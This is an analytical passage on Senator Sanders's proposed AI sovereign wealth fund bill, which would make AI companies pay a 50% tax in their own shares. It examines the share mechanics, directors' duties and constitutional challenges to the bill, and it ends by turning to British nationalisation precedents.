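The two professors also want the public to have votes, because a regulator often acts after a company has done harm, while a shareholder with a director on the board can learn of a plan early and oppose it. They argue on moral grounds that the whole public should share in the proceeds of AI, since companies built their models from everyone's work and personal data. There is a small precedent in a settlement that a judge approved in 2025 with Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that had collected people's photos from the internet. The settlement compensated those people with a 23% stake in the company.

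Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered several kinds of share. A company could issue more of every class it already has, which is simple and gives other holders of those classes a reason to protect the public's investment. The main drawback is that the public would also own part of any business unrelated to AI. The company could instead move its AI work into a separate entity and hand over shares in that entity, but insiders might find it easier to reduce the value of the public's stake if there were no other outside shareholders. Congress could also design a new type of share, with fixed rights to profits, votes or board seats, and require every AI company to issue it.

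The proposal leaves the rate to politicians, but companies would owe the tax only once so that the state would not gain control. If a company had to give the state new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company every year, the state would own a majority after 14 years. A Swedish plan of the 1970s relied on that kind of gradual accumulation.

### Which companies would owe the tax?

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any corporation or partnership whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. Related companies would have to combine their AI receipts. The bill counts four kinds of AI business: data centres, computing equipment such as chips, large AI models and advanced robotics. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. The Treasury would adjust that figure each year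 as training methods improved.

The tax would therefore reach far beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* names Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies affected. To help the Treasury find taxpayers, businesses that bought more than about $25 million of AI products or services in a year would have to report who their suppliers were. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had suggested a similar rule.

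Read literally, the definition also covers foreign companies such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the French developer Mistral, although Congress cannot change Taiwanese or French company law. A court might infer that Congress meant only American companies, because the bill has separate rules for companies that move abroad.

Those rules target inversions, in which an American company puts itself under a foreign parent to reduce its tax. The parent would still count as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its executives mainly ran the group from the United States and at least 25% of the group's staff, pay, assets or income was there. A group with substantial business in the parent's home country would be exempt. The rules would preserve the tax debt, but the Treasury might struggle to collect it in shares if the parent's home country did not recognise the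 rules.

The bill might also tax the same business twice. Suppose an AI company and its wholly owned AI subsidiary both count as taxpayers. The fund would receive half of the subsidiary directly, plus half of the parent, which would keep the other half of the subsidiary. The fund would then have a 75% economic interest in the subsidiary. The Treasury could probably prevent this by regulation.

### How many shares would they owe?

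The company must issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50% of every class afterwards. It may not use existing shares or ones it has bought back. If it later issues shares to anyone else, it must issue an equal number to the public fund. The following example shows a company with 1,000 million shares outstanding that later sells 100 million to an investor.

| Stage | Original holders | New investor | Public fund | Total shares |
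|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 1,000 million (100%) | None | None | 1,000 million |
| After the tax | 1,000 million (50%) | None | 1,000 million (50%) | 2,000 million |
| After the later sale | 1,000 million (45.5%) | 100 million (4.5%) | 1,100 million (50%) | 2,200 million |

Without the tax, the same 100 million shares would have given the investor 9.1%. A well-informed investor would pay less per share because of the smaller stake, so the cost would fall on the original holders. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion after the initial tax and raises another $5 billion. Its value rises to $105 billion, and the fund's half rises from $50 billion to $52.5 billion, although the fund has paid nothing. The new investor owns $5 billion of stock, which leaves the original holders with $47.5 billion, $2.5 billion less than before.

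The fund thus gains half of whatever a company raises by selling shares. If OpenAI had already paid the tax and then raised the $20 billion it is seeking, its existing private holders would lose $10 billion to the fund.

This could discourage investment more than the initial tax does. If a company paid for a data centre by selling shares, the data centre would have to add at least $2 of value for every $1 it cost before the original holders gained anything. If the company used profits or borrowed money, $1 would be enough, because the fund would bear half the cost. Large, profitable companies could adapt fairly easily, but a loss-making AI developer that depends on selling shares could not.

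The matching rule also applies to shares that employees receive as pay, including through options granted before the bill becomes law. A company that gave an engineer $100,000 of stock would have to give the fund the same amount. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls the tax "one-time", but a growing company would owe it again each time it issued shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not propose matching shares.

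The fund's stake could also rise above half. If the company in the table bought back 200 million shares from private holders soon after paying the tax, the fund would own 1,000 million of the remaining 1,800 million, or 55.6%. *An End to AI Competition*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, describes the stake as permanently fixed at 50%, which doesn't account for buybacks.

The penalty for underpaying is probably meant to raise the fund's stake from 50% to 60%, which in the example means 1,500 million new shares instead of 1,000 million. As written, though, the company would owe the original tax plus the difference between 1,500 million shares and the number it paid. A company that paid nothing would therefore owe 2,500 million shares, giving the fund 71%. Existing tax law excuses taxpayers who made an honest mistake for a good reason, and that defence would probably apply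 here too. The fine for failing to file a return is only $1 million.

### Overriding charters and directors' duties

The bill deals with most of the company-law obstacles to a gift by requiring the company to issue the shares, despite any limit on authorised shares in its charter or any approval requirement in its governing documents. Because the directors would not be choosing to give away company property, a stockholder would have little basis for accusing them of waste.

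Congress can do this because a company's charter gets its legal force from state law, and under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. But courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they set state company law aside. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), minority stockholders complained that a merger under Delaware law had forced them out at too low a price. The Supreme Court held that unfairness alone was not fraud under federal securities law, partly because Congress had not clearly indicated that it meant to override so much state law.

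Congress has overridden state corporate law before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans most personal loans from public companies to their directors and executives, although Delaware law permits such loans. Federal bankruptcy law lets a court approve a plan that cancels a company's old shares and issues new ones without the stockholders' consent. The Sanders bill is explicit enough to override a Delaware charter if the tax itself is constitutional.

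The override clause covers governing documents but does not mention ordinary contracts. Many loan agreements let the lender demand repayment if someone gains control of the borrower. Some set the threshold at more than 50%, so a fund with exactly half might not give the lender that right, but a buyback or the underpayment penalty could push the fund's stake above half.

The bill would also change what some directors may lawfully do. The commission that runs the fund would choose representatives for company boards. These representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Advancing these goals would count as a "proper purpose" even if it hurt the company's finances or its other stockholders, and nobody could sue a representative for advancing them.

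A representative of the fund could safely put the public ahead of stockholders, unlike Newmark and Buckmaster at craigslist. For example, the representative could vote to delay a profitable model because it seemed unsafe, even at an ordinary corporation with no public benefit in its charter. The protection would not cover taking bribes or selling company secrets.

The other directors would keep their usual duties under Delaware law. American Action Forum reads the bill as also protecting private directors who vote with the government's representatives, but the text is less clear. It expressly protects the representatives and stops anyone from challenging a board action for advancing the goals. A stockholder might still accuse a private director of disloyalty for supporting the action, but would have trouble winning damages for a decision the court could not question.

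### Preferred shares and special classes

Because the new shares must match every existing class, the fund would receive preferred shares as well as common ones. Preferred holders have the right to get their money back first in a sale, known as a liquidation preference. The bill has no special rule for this right, so the fund's preferred shares would almost certainly carry it too, although the fund had paid nothing for them.

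Suppose founders and employees hold 700 million common shares and investors hold 300 million preferred shares that cost $100 each. In a sale, a preferred holder can either take $100 per share or convert each share into a common one. The table shows what each group receives at three sale prices, ignoring any anti-dilution clause.

| Sale price | Founders and employees, without tax | Founders and employees, with tax | Investors, without tax | Investors, with tax | Fund |
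|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $30 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| $100 billion | $70 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| $300 billion | $210 billion | $105 billion | $90 billion | $45 billion | $150 billion |

The fund always receives half, but the preference determines who bears the loss. In a $100 billion sale, the investors lose nothing, while the founders and employees lose $50 billion. The number of preferred shares has doubled to 600 million, so their holders can claim $60 billion before the common stockholders receive anything. The preference matters most before an IPO, while the preferred stock is still outstanding.

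A weighted-average anti-dilution clause would shift still more of the tax burden onto founders and employees. Because the company would be issuing 1,000 million shares for nothing, each preferred share would convert into two common shares. The fund would still own half of the company because it owns half of the preferred stock, but the founders and employees would own 26.9% after conversion instead of 35%. The bill does not clearly override such clauses.

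Special voting classes create a different problem. Anthropic would have to issue the fund a second copy of the founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general votes. If the two shares split the 50.1% equally, the fund would cast exactly half of all general votes and the founders would lose their majority. If each share carried 50.1%, the votes would add up to more than 100%.

The fund would also receive half of Class T, the stock that lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors. Neither the Trust nor the fund could then elect those directors alone. Delaware law generally keeps directors in office until their successors are elected, so a tied vote would leave the existing directors in place.

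At OpenAI, the fund's say in choosing directors would depend on how the company has written the Foundation's right to appoint them. If the right comes with a class of stock, the fund would receive shares of that class. If the charter or a contract gives the right directly to the Foundation, the fund would not receive an equivalent right, and might own half of OpenAI without being able to choose any directors.

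At a company with one class of stock and no special rights, the fund could elect the whole board. In Delaware, the candidates with the most votes win unless the company has chosen another rule, and some private stockholders never vote. The bill directs the commission to elect as many representatives as its shares allow. This could give the fund control of these companies, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted the public to have a say in them.

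### Can a large company split itself in 90 days?

The article treated a separate AI entity as one way of collecting the tax. The bill would instead require companies with other businesses to separate their AI work first, and the government would then take matching shares in the separated company. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would have to make existing companies complete the separation within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

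After separation, the AI company could not run, finance or own shares in any other kind of business. It also could not share a director or officer with an organisation that is not a taxable AI company, or enter a joint venture with one. Directors who sit on the boards of both OpenAI's Foundation and its business would have to leave one of them.

The bill also forbids any entity with another kind of business to "hold" an AI company, but it doesn't define "hold." If owning any shares counts as holding, Microsoft would have to sell its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google their stakes in Anthropic. Many investment funds might have to sell too. The rule would be far more workable if it covered only owners that control the AI company.

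Ninety days is not a realistic deadline for a company like Alphabet to separate its AI business. AT&T took about two years to break up its telephone business after agreeing to do so in January 1982, and General Electric took well over two years to split into three companies in the 2020s. Alphabet would have to divide staff, contracts and data centres that serve its search and email products as well as its AI models. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, points out that AI is now built into almost all the services of companies like Alphabet.

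The bill does not make clear what would happen if Alphabet missed the separation deadline. One sentence postpones the tax until the separation is complete. Another imposes it on the separated company no later than the deadline, but that company might not exist by then. Alphabet could argue that it owed nothing, and the bill sets no specific penalty for failing to separate.

### How would the fund pay people?

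Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The leaders would have to consult the other party for only five of the seven seats, although Sanders's office calls these lists bipartisan. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

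The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and report each year on what its commissioners did on company boards. The second requirement looks like a drafting error, because another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards. The drafters presumably meant the commission's representatives.

Sanders's office estimated in June that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That figure is 5% of the fund's value, or $350 billion, divided among roughly 340 million people. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year on direct payments and services such as health care, but Congress would still have to pass a law releasing the money.

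The fund might not have the cash to pay out 5% a year. Axios asks how it could do so when it is not allowed to sell its shares. The bill is slightly less strict than that. It says that paying people must not require a sale, but nothing in it clearly stops the commission from choosing to sell. If the commission keeps the shares, the fund has to rely on dividends. If the companies paid out 0.5% of their value each year, the fund would receive $35 billion, a tenth of what it needed. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares, but the bill gives the commission no express power to borrow. The fund could also use its votes to demand larger dividends, but that would leave the companies with less to invest.

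### Objections and replies

Axios also objects that the tax would take money from ordinary Americans by diluting their pension funds. The professors reply in their article that most of the cost would fall on the shareholders best able to pay. At Sanders's estimate, the fund would be worth about $20,600 per person. Someone with $30,000 of AI shares would lose $15,000, which is less than that, so most small savers would come out ahead on paper. But they could sell their shares at any time, while their benefit from the fund would depend on Congress.

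American Action Forum, a think tank, worries that the bill could weaken competition. The commission's representatives would sit on the boards of rival companies and pursue the same goals at each, which could lead the companies to behave alike. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. That doubt is reasonable, since representatives could push several companies towards the same policy without discussing it.

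R Street wrongly describes the tax as a levy on gross receipts, which the bill uses only to decide who must pay. Its warning about bailouts is stronger, because the bill stops the fund from rescuing a failing AI company but does not stop Congress from doing so. Investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac expected the federal government to rescue the companies, and it did, even though their debt expressly lacked a government guarantee. R Street adds that a president would have reason to press companies for higher payouts before an election.

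The professors accept that their tax would reduce investment and might slow AI development, but they consider those risks smaller than the harm AI is already doing. They also think AI is lucrative enough to keep attracting investors. That argument is more convincing for the small, one-time stake they proposed than for a 50% tax that also applies to every later share issue.

The professors answer the charge of socialism by pointing to American public pension plans, which hold $5.3 trillion in assets, including large amounts of private companies' stock. Those plans bought their shares, however, and the professors acknowledge that acquiring shares through a tax is new. After Sanders introduced his bill, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argued in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax was still the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. Other critics argue that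 a tax paid in shares would be an unconstitutional taking, whatever Congress called it.

Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee that day. On 5 November, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) still described it only as introduced. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

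## Would a tax paid in shares survive a constitutional challenge?

Congress has broad power to tax, but no court has considered a federal tax that companies must pay in their own stock. Critics could argue that Sanders's levy is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. They could also argue that it is a taking rather than a tax. If a court accepted the direct-tax argument, the tax would be void and the companies could recover their shares. If it found a taking, the government might keep the shares but would owe compensation of about $7 trillion, based on Sanders's estimate of the fund's value.

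A company would probably have to issue the shares before it could make either argument. The Anti-Injunction Act bars most lawsuits to stop the government from collecting a tax, so taxpayers normally pay first and then sue for a refund. The fund could vote the shares while the case went on.

### Why apportionment would defeat the tax

Apportionment means that a direct tax must be divided among the states in proportion to their populations. In *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*, the tax scholar Glogower calls this impossible or impracticable for any modern progressive tax.

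Suppose two states have the same population, but the AI companies in one are worth $1 trillion and those in the other only $10 billion. To raise $100 billion, Congress would have to collect $50 billion from each state. That would be 5% of the companies' value in the first state and 500% in the second. A state with no AI companies would also have a quota, but no companies to pay it.

The Sanders bill sets the same 50% rate in every state, so it fails if the tax is direct. The Constitution doesn't define "direct," but everyone agrees it covers taxes on land and taxes of a fixed amount per person. In 1895 the Supreme Court extended the term to a tax on income from property. The Sixteenth Amendment reversed that result in 1913 by letting Congress tax income without apportionment. A Fox News column attacking a separate wealth tax from Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna stresses that the amendment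 covers only income taxes.

An equity tax is hard to describe as an income tax, because a company could owe it without ever having made a profit. In *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920), the Supreme Court considered a dividend that Standard Oil of California had paid in new shares. Every shareholder, including Myrtle Macomber, received one new share for every two they owned. The Court held 5–4 that the new shares were not income to her, because she still owned the same fraction of the company. Congress therefore could not tax the dividend without apportionment.

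The Court returned to the subject in *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore had invested $40,000 in an Indian company that reinvested its profits and paid them nothing. Under a 2017 law, they still owed $14,729 in tax on their share of those profits. The Court upheld the tax, 7–2, because the company had earned the income and Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. The majority expressly left open whether Congress may tax wealth, or a rise in the value of property that the owner has not sold. Four Justices thought the Sixteenth Amendment covers only realised income, such as a gain from a sale.

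### A tax on doing business, or on owning a business?

Supporters therefore need the levy to count as an excise, a tax on an activity or transaction, which Congress does not have to apportion. The U.S. Senate bill calls it an "excise tax on systemically important AI activity". Courts look past such labels, but there is good precedent for treating the levy as an excise.

In 1909, when Congress still could not tax income from property without apportionment, it charged companies 1% of their net income above $5,000. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the tax in *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911) as an excise on doing business in corporate form, with income used only to determine how much each company paid. Congress later used the value of stock in the same way. The Revenue Act of 1918 imposed a yearly excise on companies for carrying on business, set at $1 for every $1,000 of their stock's value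 above $5,000, and Sanders's rate would be 500 times as high.

Opponents can reply that AI activity barely affects how much a company would owe. If two companies each had $1 billion in AI receipts, but investors valued one at $10 billion and the other at $100 billion, the first would owe $5 billion and the second $50 billion. A company that later abandoned AI would not get its shares back. Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend that rule by noting that a business that becomes a nonprofit gets no refund of earlier taxes. But they concede in a footnote that their tax, though potentially an excise, would probably look like a property tax "in economic effect."

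The bill's matching rule for later share issues is easier to defend because a transaction triggers the tax. In *Thomas v. United States* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld an unapportioned stamp tax on sales of stock.

*Flint* would probably be enough to uphold a small equity tax, but it is a much weaker precedent for a 50% tax. The companies in *Flint* paid some money and kept their businesses, whereas here the government would own half of the company's equity, which was supposed only to measure the tax.

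Glogower thinks the courts are asking the wrong question. He argues that the framers adopted apportionment as a deliberately vague compromise in their dispute over slavery and seats in the House of Representatives. For the next century, the Supreme Court declined to call a tax direct when doing so would seriously obstruct Congress. The broader reading of "direct tax" that began in 1895 protects financial wealth, most of which belongs to rich people, while Congress can tax wages almost without limit.

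He would instead have judges consider how Congress passed a tax, who pays it, on what basis, and how heavy the burden is. An equity tax would do fairly well on the first factor because Congress would have to vote for it openly. It would do worse on the burden because it takes half of a company at once. So even a court that accepted his theory might reject the Sanders bill but uphold a smaller version. Given the opinions in *Moore*, the Supreme Court is unlikely to adopt his theory soon.

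The apportionment requirement binds only Congress, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that a state such as California could avoid it by imposing the tax itself. Unlike Congress, however, California could not override a Delaware charter, so it might be unable to make a company create the shares.

### A tax paid in oyster shells

The best precedent for collecting a tax in property comes from Maryland. In the 1920s the state's oyster beds were running out, and experts advised lawmakers that young oysters needed empty shells to grow on. A 1927 law required each oyster packer to pay $25 for a licence and to hand over 10% of the shells from that season's oysters. Leonard & Leonard, a partnership that had packed 50,000 bushels in the 1926 season, offered the $25 but refused to give up the shells.

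In *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that required oyster packers to give the state 10% of their empty shells or their market value in cash. The state's Conservation Department, not the packers, chose the form of payment. Justice McReynolds reasoned that Maryland could lawfully charge packers 10% of the shells' value in money, so it could also demand the shells themselves, because the result for the packer was "not materially different". He added that the shells were not worth much and that returning them to the bay would help the packers.

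Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely heavily on *Leonard*. The Court called the shells "ordinary articles of commerce", and the professors think corporate stock fits that description too. But McReynolds's reasoning depends on an equivalent cash tax being lawful. If Congress cannot charge a company half its value in cash without apportionment, *Leonard* doesn't allow it to demand half the shares instead. The apportionment rule didn't apply to Maryland's tax because Maryland is a state.

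The Supreme Court also narrowed *Leonard* in *Horne*, the 2015 raisin case, where the government cited it to defend its demand for part of the growers' crop. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the oyster packers had accepted Maryland's power to tax their business as a privilege, and that wild oysters belonged to the state before anyone caught them. The growers owned their raisins, and selling them was not a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop.

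One finding in the Sanders bill could help the government answer *Horne* by declaring AI "a public resource" that gets its value from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. If a court accepted that, the AI companies would look more like packers who had taken Maryland's oysters. But the United States does not own those books and songs. Authors hold the copyright in many of them, and nobody owns the rest. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) adds that almost everything people make draws on earlier knowledge, so the same argument would justify confiscating houses and refrigerators.

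### Are shares close enough to money?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard fungibility as the biggest obstacle. Property is fungible if any unit is as good as any other, as with dollar bills. The fungibility test comes from a reading of *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Congress had ordered a company that left the coal business in the 1960s to help pay for retired miners' health care, at a cost of $50 million to $100 million. Four Justices thought this was a taking. Justice Kennedy also thought it was unconstitutional, but for a different reason. He and the four dissenters thought that a general duty to pay money was not a taking.

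On this reading, the government taxes people when it demands money and takes their property when it demands a particular asset. The professors argue that financiers commonly treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, but acknowledge that no court has tested the point.

The argument works best for Anthropic's Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq. OpenAI's shares have no comparable market, and a copy of the single Class F share that gives Anthropic's founders their majority would not be interchangeable with anything an investor can buy. The Court also found a taking in *Horne* even though raisins are about as fungible as goods can be. The professors' own goals further weaken their case for treating shares as another form of money. They want the votes that shares carry, which cash would not provide, and they recommend that the public fund not trade the shares.

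Supporters could make a better argument by comparing the tax to the corporate income tax, which courts do not treat as a taking. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes a proposal by the economist Dean Baker to replace the corporate income tax with government-owned stock. The government already collects 21% of a company's profits and bears part of its losses, because the company can deduct them from later profits. Non-voting shares equal to 21% of the company would give the government a similar financial interest.

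That comparison justifies a claim on profits but not on voting rights. The Volokh Conspiracy treats the aim of gaining control as a clear sign that the Sanders plan is a taking. Avi-Yonah considers regulation the main advantage of an equity tax and wants the government to have even more control, through a "golden share" with special powers. But government control also makes the tax harder to defend in court.

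Another problem is that the bill never states the tax in dollars. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), Geraldine Tyler owed a Minnesota county about $15,000 in property tax, penalties and costs on her condominium. The county seized it, sold it for $40,000 and kept all the money. The Supreme Court unanimously held that she had a valid claim to the remaining $25,000, because a government that seizes property to collect a tax may not keep more than the taxpayer owes.

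Under the Sanders bill, the taxpayer owes half the shares, so the government could never collect more than it is owed by taking them. Opponents can object that this reasoning would make *Tyler* meaningless, since the county could have defined its tax as "the condominium". Supporters can partly answer with *Leonard*, where Maryland also stated its tax as a percentage of the shells. However, the Maryland law also fixed a cash equivalent, which the Sanders bill does not. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the largest constitutional question their proposal raises is whether a tax must be stated in cash.

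### Whose property is a share that did not exist before?

The professors' other main argument is that a new issue "does not confiscate the shares previously held, but simply dilutes their value". An investor with 100 shares before the tax still has 100 afterwards. The company doesn't lose anything it owned either, because unissued shares are not an asset.

Company law suggests that the company does suffer a loss. *Brookfield* and *Starr* stopped stockholders from suing over dilution because the claim for that loss belonged to the company. A company that must issue half its stock for nothing loses what it could have charged for those shares. Unlike AIG's board, an AI company's board would have strong reason to sue if Congress had overruled it.

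Opponents can also cite *Macomber*. The new shares gave Mrs Macomber no income because her fraction of the company stayed the same. By that logic, an investor who keeps 100 shares but whose stake falls from 10% of the company to 5% has lost half of what those shares represent. Congress would produce the same result by ordering every investor to surrender half of their shares. It is hard to see why the Constitution would forbid that order but allow a tax paid in new shares.

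Even if a court accepted the distinction, challengers could ask it to apply the more lenient test for regulations. A 50% loss would not normally be enough to win, since the Supreme Court has upheld land-use rules that cut a property's value by 75% or more. But the government did not acquire what those landowners lost, whereas here it would receive the whole amount.

The government's best reply is that the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that taxes, even at high rates, are not takings. The top rate of federal income tax reached 94% in 1944, and the estate tax still takes up to 40% of the largest fortunes. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916), the Court left an exception for a supposed tax so arbitrary that it is really "a confiscation of property", but it has almost never applied that exception.

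A post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues that calling a seizure a tax cannot settle whether it is constitutional, because otherwise Congress could take over a house and call it an in-kind tax. The post also cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982) to show that even a small appropriation is a taking. In that case, New York had to compensate a landlord for making her accept a cable box on her roof. The post appeared before Sanders published his bill, so it does not address the use of new shares.

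Bearer-Friend and Polcz quote Glogower's three signs of a taking: the demand falls on a particular person, concerns particular property or serves a particular public purpose. The bill looks like a taking in the second respect, because it demands stock in a specific company. It looks more like a tax in the other two, because it applies to every company above a threshold and lets Congress spend the proceeds on anything from cash payments to housing.

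A court could reasonably uphold a tax of 2% or 5% paid in non-voting stock, but challengers have the better case against a 50% tax paid in stock with full voting rights.

### Retroactivity, a small class of taxpayers and the House

The bill covers tax years that begin after 31 December 2025. If Congress passed it in 2027, a company could owe half its stock because of what it earned from AI in 2026. The Supreme Court allows some retroactive tax changes. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), it upheld an amendment that closed an estate-tax loophole and reached back more than a year. But it distinguished older cases that had struck down wholly new retroactive taxes, and an equity tax would be wholly new. Congress could avoid the issue by counting only receipts earned after the bill became law.

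Investors might also argue that the tax would take value they had built up over many years. That argument is weak by itself, because any property tax does the same. *Eastern Enterprises* gives it some support, since the four Justices who found a taking objected to a severe burden on a small group that could not have anticipated it. But anyone who has invested in an AI company since June 2026 would struggle to show that they could not have anticipated the tax.

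The small number of taxpayers should not matter much. Courts ask only whether Congress had a rational reason to tax a group separately, and in *Leonard* the Supreme Court found "abundant reason" to single out oyster packers. The group may not be small anyway, since Axios describes the range of companies covered as "massive". The Constitution also requires excises to be "uniform throughout the United States", but that rule mainly stops Congress from favouring some states over others.

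The bill's findings accuse "a small number of oligarchs" of having "essentially stolen" creative work. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial, and challengers would quote those words as evidence that Congress wanted to punish. They would probably lose, because the tax depends on a company's receipts and the bill names nobody. A federal appeals court rejected the same argument from TikTok, even though Congress had named TikTok in the law. Sanders could still reduce the risk by deleting the accusation, which would not change the tax.

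A more technical objection is that the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House of Representatives, and Sanders introduced his in the Senate. Congress could fix this by passing a House bill with the same contents.

### The commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court undermined the independence of the commission that would run the fund. Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress had used the same words to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission. President Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025 without claiming either had done anything wrong, and one, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

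In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court Justices ruled for Trump, holding that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises his executive power. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed independent commissions. The Court found that the Federal Trade Commission exercises executive power because it can make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies.

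The AI commission would do none of those things. Its defenders could compare it to pension fund trustees, who also vote shares. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes a broader test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". Choosing private companies' directors to promote worker welfare and public safety comes close to meeting that test. The bill also places the commission inside the Treasury.

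Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the commission as modelled on the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause. But the majority relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress had designed to keep monetary policy away from politicians. The Federal Reserve is the only exception so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

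A fund that owns technology stocks has no comparable historical precedent. The closest institution from the founding period may be the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back government debt. As the Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter*, most of the commission's members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss at any time.

The commissioners' protection from removal would therefore probably not survive. The tax itself could survive, because the Court has usually struck out an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the law in force. That result might trouble the bill's supporters more than its opponents, because a president who could dismiss all seven commissioners would have great influence over half the votes at many of the country's largest AI companies. The Volokh Conspiracy raises the question of whether progressives would want Trump to have that kind of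 control.

The rule that the president must choose commissioners from congressional leaders' lists could also be challenged. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that congressional leaders could not themselves appoint members of the Federal Election Commission. Under this bill, the president would still nominate the commissioners. The Court has accepted that Congress may set qualifications for an office, but in *Myers v. United States* (1926) it warned against limits so tight that they are "in effect legislative designation". The bill sets no minimum length for the lists, so the Speaker could submit a single name, which a court would probably treat as an appointment by Congress.

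Congress has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. The bill allows at most four commissioners from one party, so a five-vote rule would require agreement between commissioners of different affiliations. It would also prevent four allies of a president from running the fund alone after the president dismissed the other three. In that case, the fund could not vote its shares until the Senate confirmed replacements, which might benefit the companies' managers.

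### Which objections matter most, and what would weaken them?

The greatest threat to the 50% tax is the objection that it is a taking, followed by the objection that it is a direct tax. The challenge to the commissioners' protection is more likely to succeed than either, but even if it did, the government would keep the shares.

| Objection, from most to least dangerous for the tax | Strength against the Sanders bill | Change that would weaken it |
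|---|---|---|
| It is a taking | Strong | A much lower rate, non-voting shares and a right to pay cash |
| It is an unapportioned direct tax | Serious, but uncertain | Basing the tax on AI receipts instead of equity |
| The president must be able to remove commissioners | Very strong, but would probably leave the tax in force | Removal at will, with a five-vote rule |
| Congress controls the appointments | Moderate, and would probably leave the tax in force | Advisory lists, or several names on each |
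| It is retroactive | Fairly weak | Counting only receipts after the bill becomes law |
| It singles out or punishes a small group | Weak | Deleting the accusation of theft |

The two changes that would most help the tax survive a constitutional challenge would also greatly reduce what the public received. If companies could pay in cash, profitable ones might do so to keep the government from voting as a shareholder. The fund would then hold shares mainly in companies that were short of money.

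Basing the tax on receipts would make it a more conventional excise but would give the government small stakes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has $20 billion a year in AI receipts. A 10% excise paid in shares would transfer $2 billion a year, or 0.4% of the company. Even a 100% excise would raise less in a year than the $25 billion that a 5% stake is worth.

Congress could collect the smaller tax every year, with a ceiling to prevent the complete dilution of private owners that Avi-Yonah warns about. If the company's value and receipts stayed the same, the public would need about 13 years at 0.4% a year to build the 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving away at once.

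## How have other countries moved company shares to the state?

Other governments have tried several of the methods now under discussion in the United States. Britain has taken every share in a company by order. Sweden debated making companies issue new shares, but settled for a tax that paid for share purchases. Chinese state bodies have bought 1% stakes that come with a board seat. Some shareholders received the market price and others nothing.

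### Britain: every share in a bank, overnight

Britain's Parliament can transfer a company's shares to the government by passing an Act, and no British court can strike the Act down. According to the Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?*, judges can only declare that an Act breaches the European Convention on Human Rights. If the government ignores the declaration, the owners can take their case to the European Court of Human Rights.

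Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, borrowed much of its money from financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not pay its debts on time, although on paper its assets were worth more than its liabilities. In September, depositors withdrew £4.45 billion in three days. By the end of the year, the Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion. Two private rescue proposals depended on continued public support, and the government thought neither was good value.

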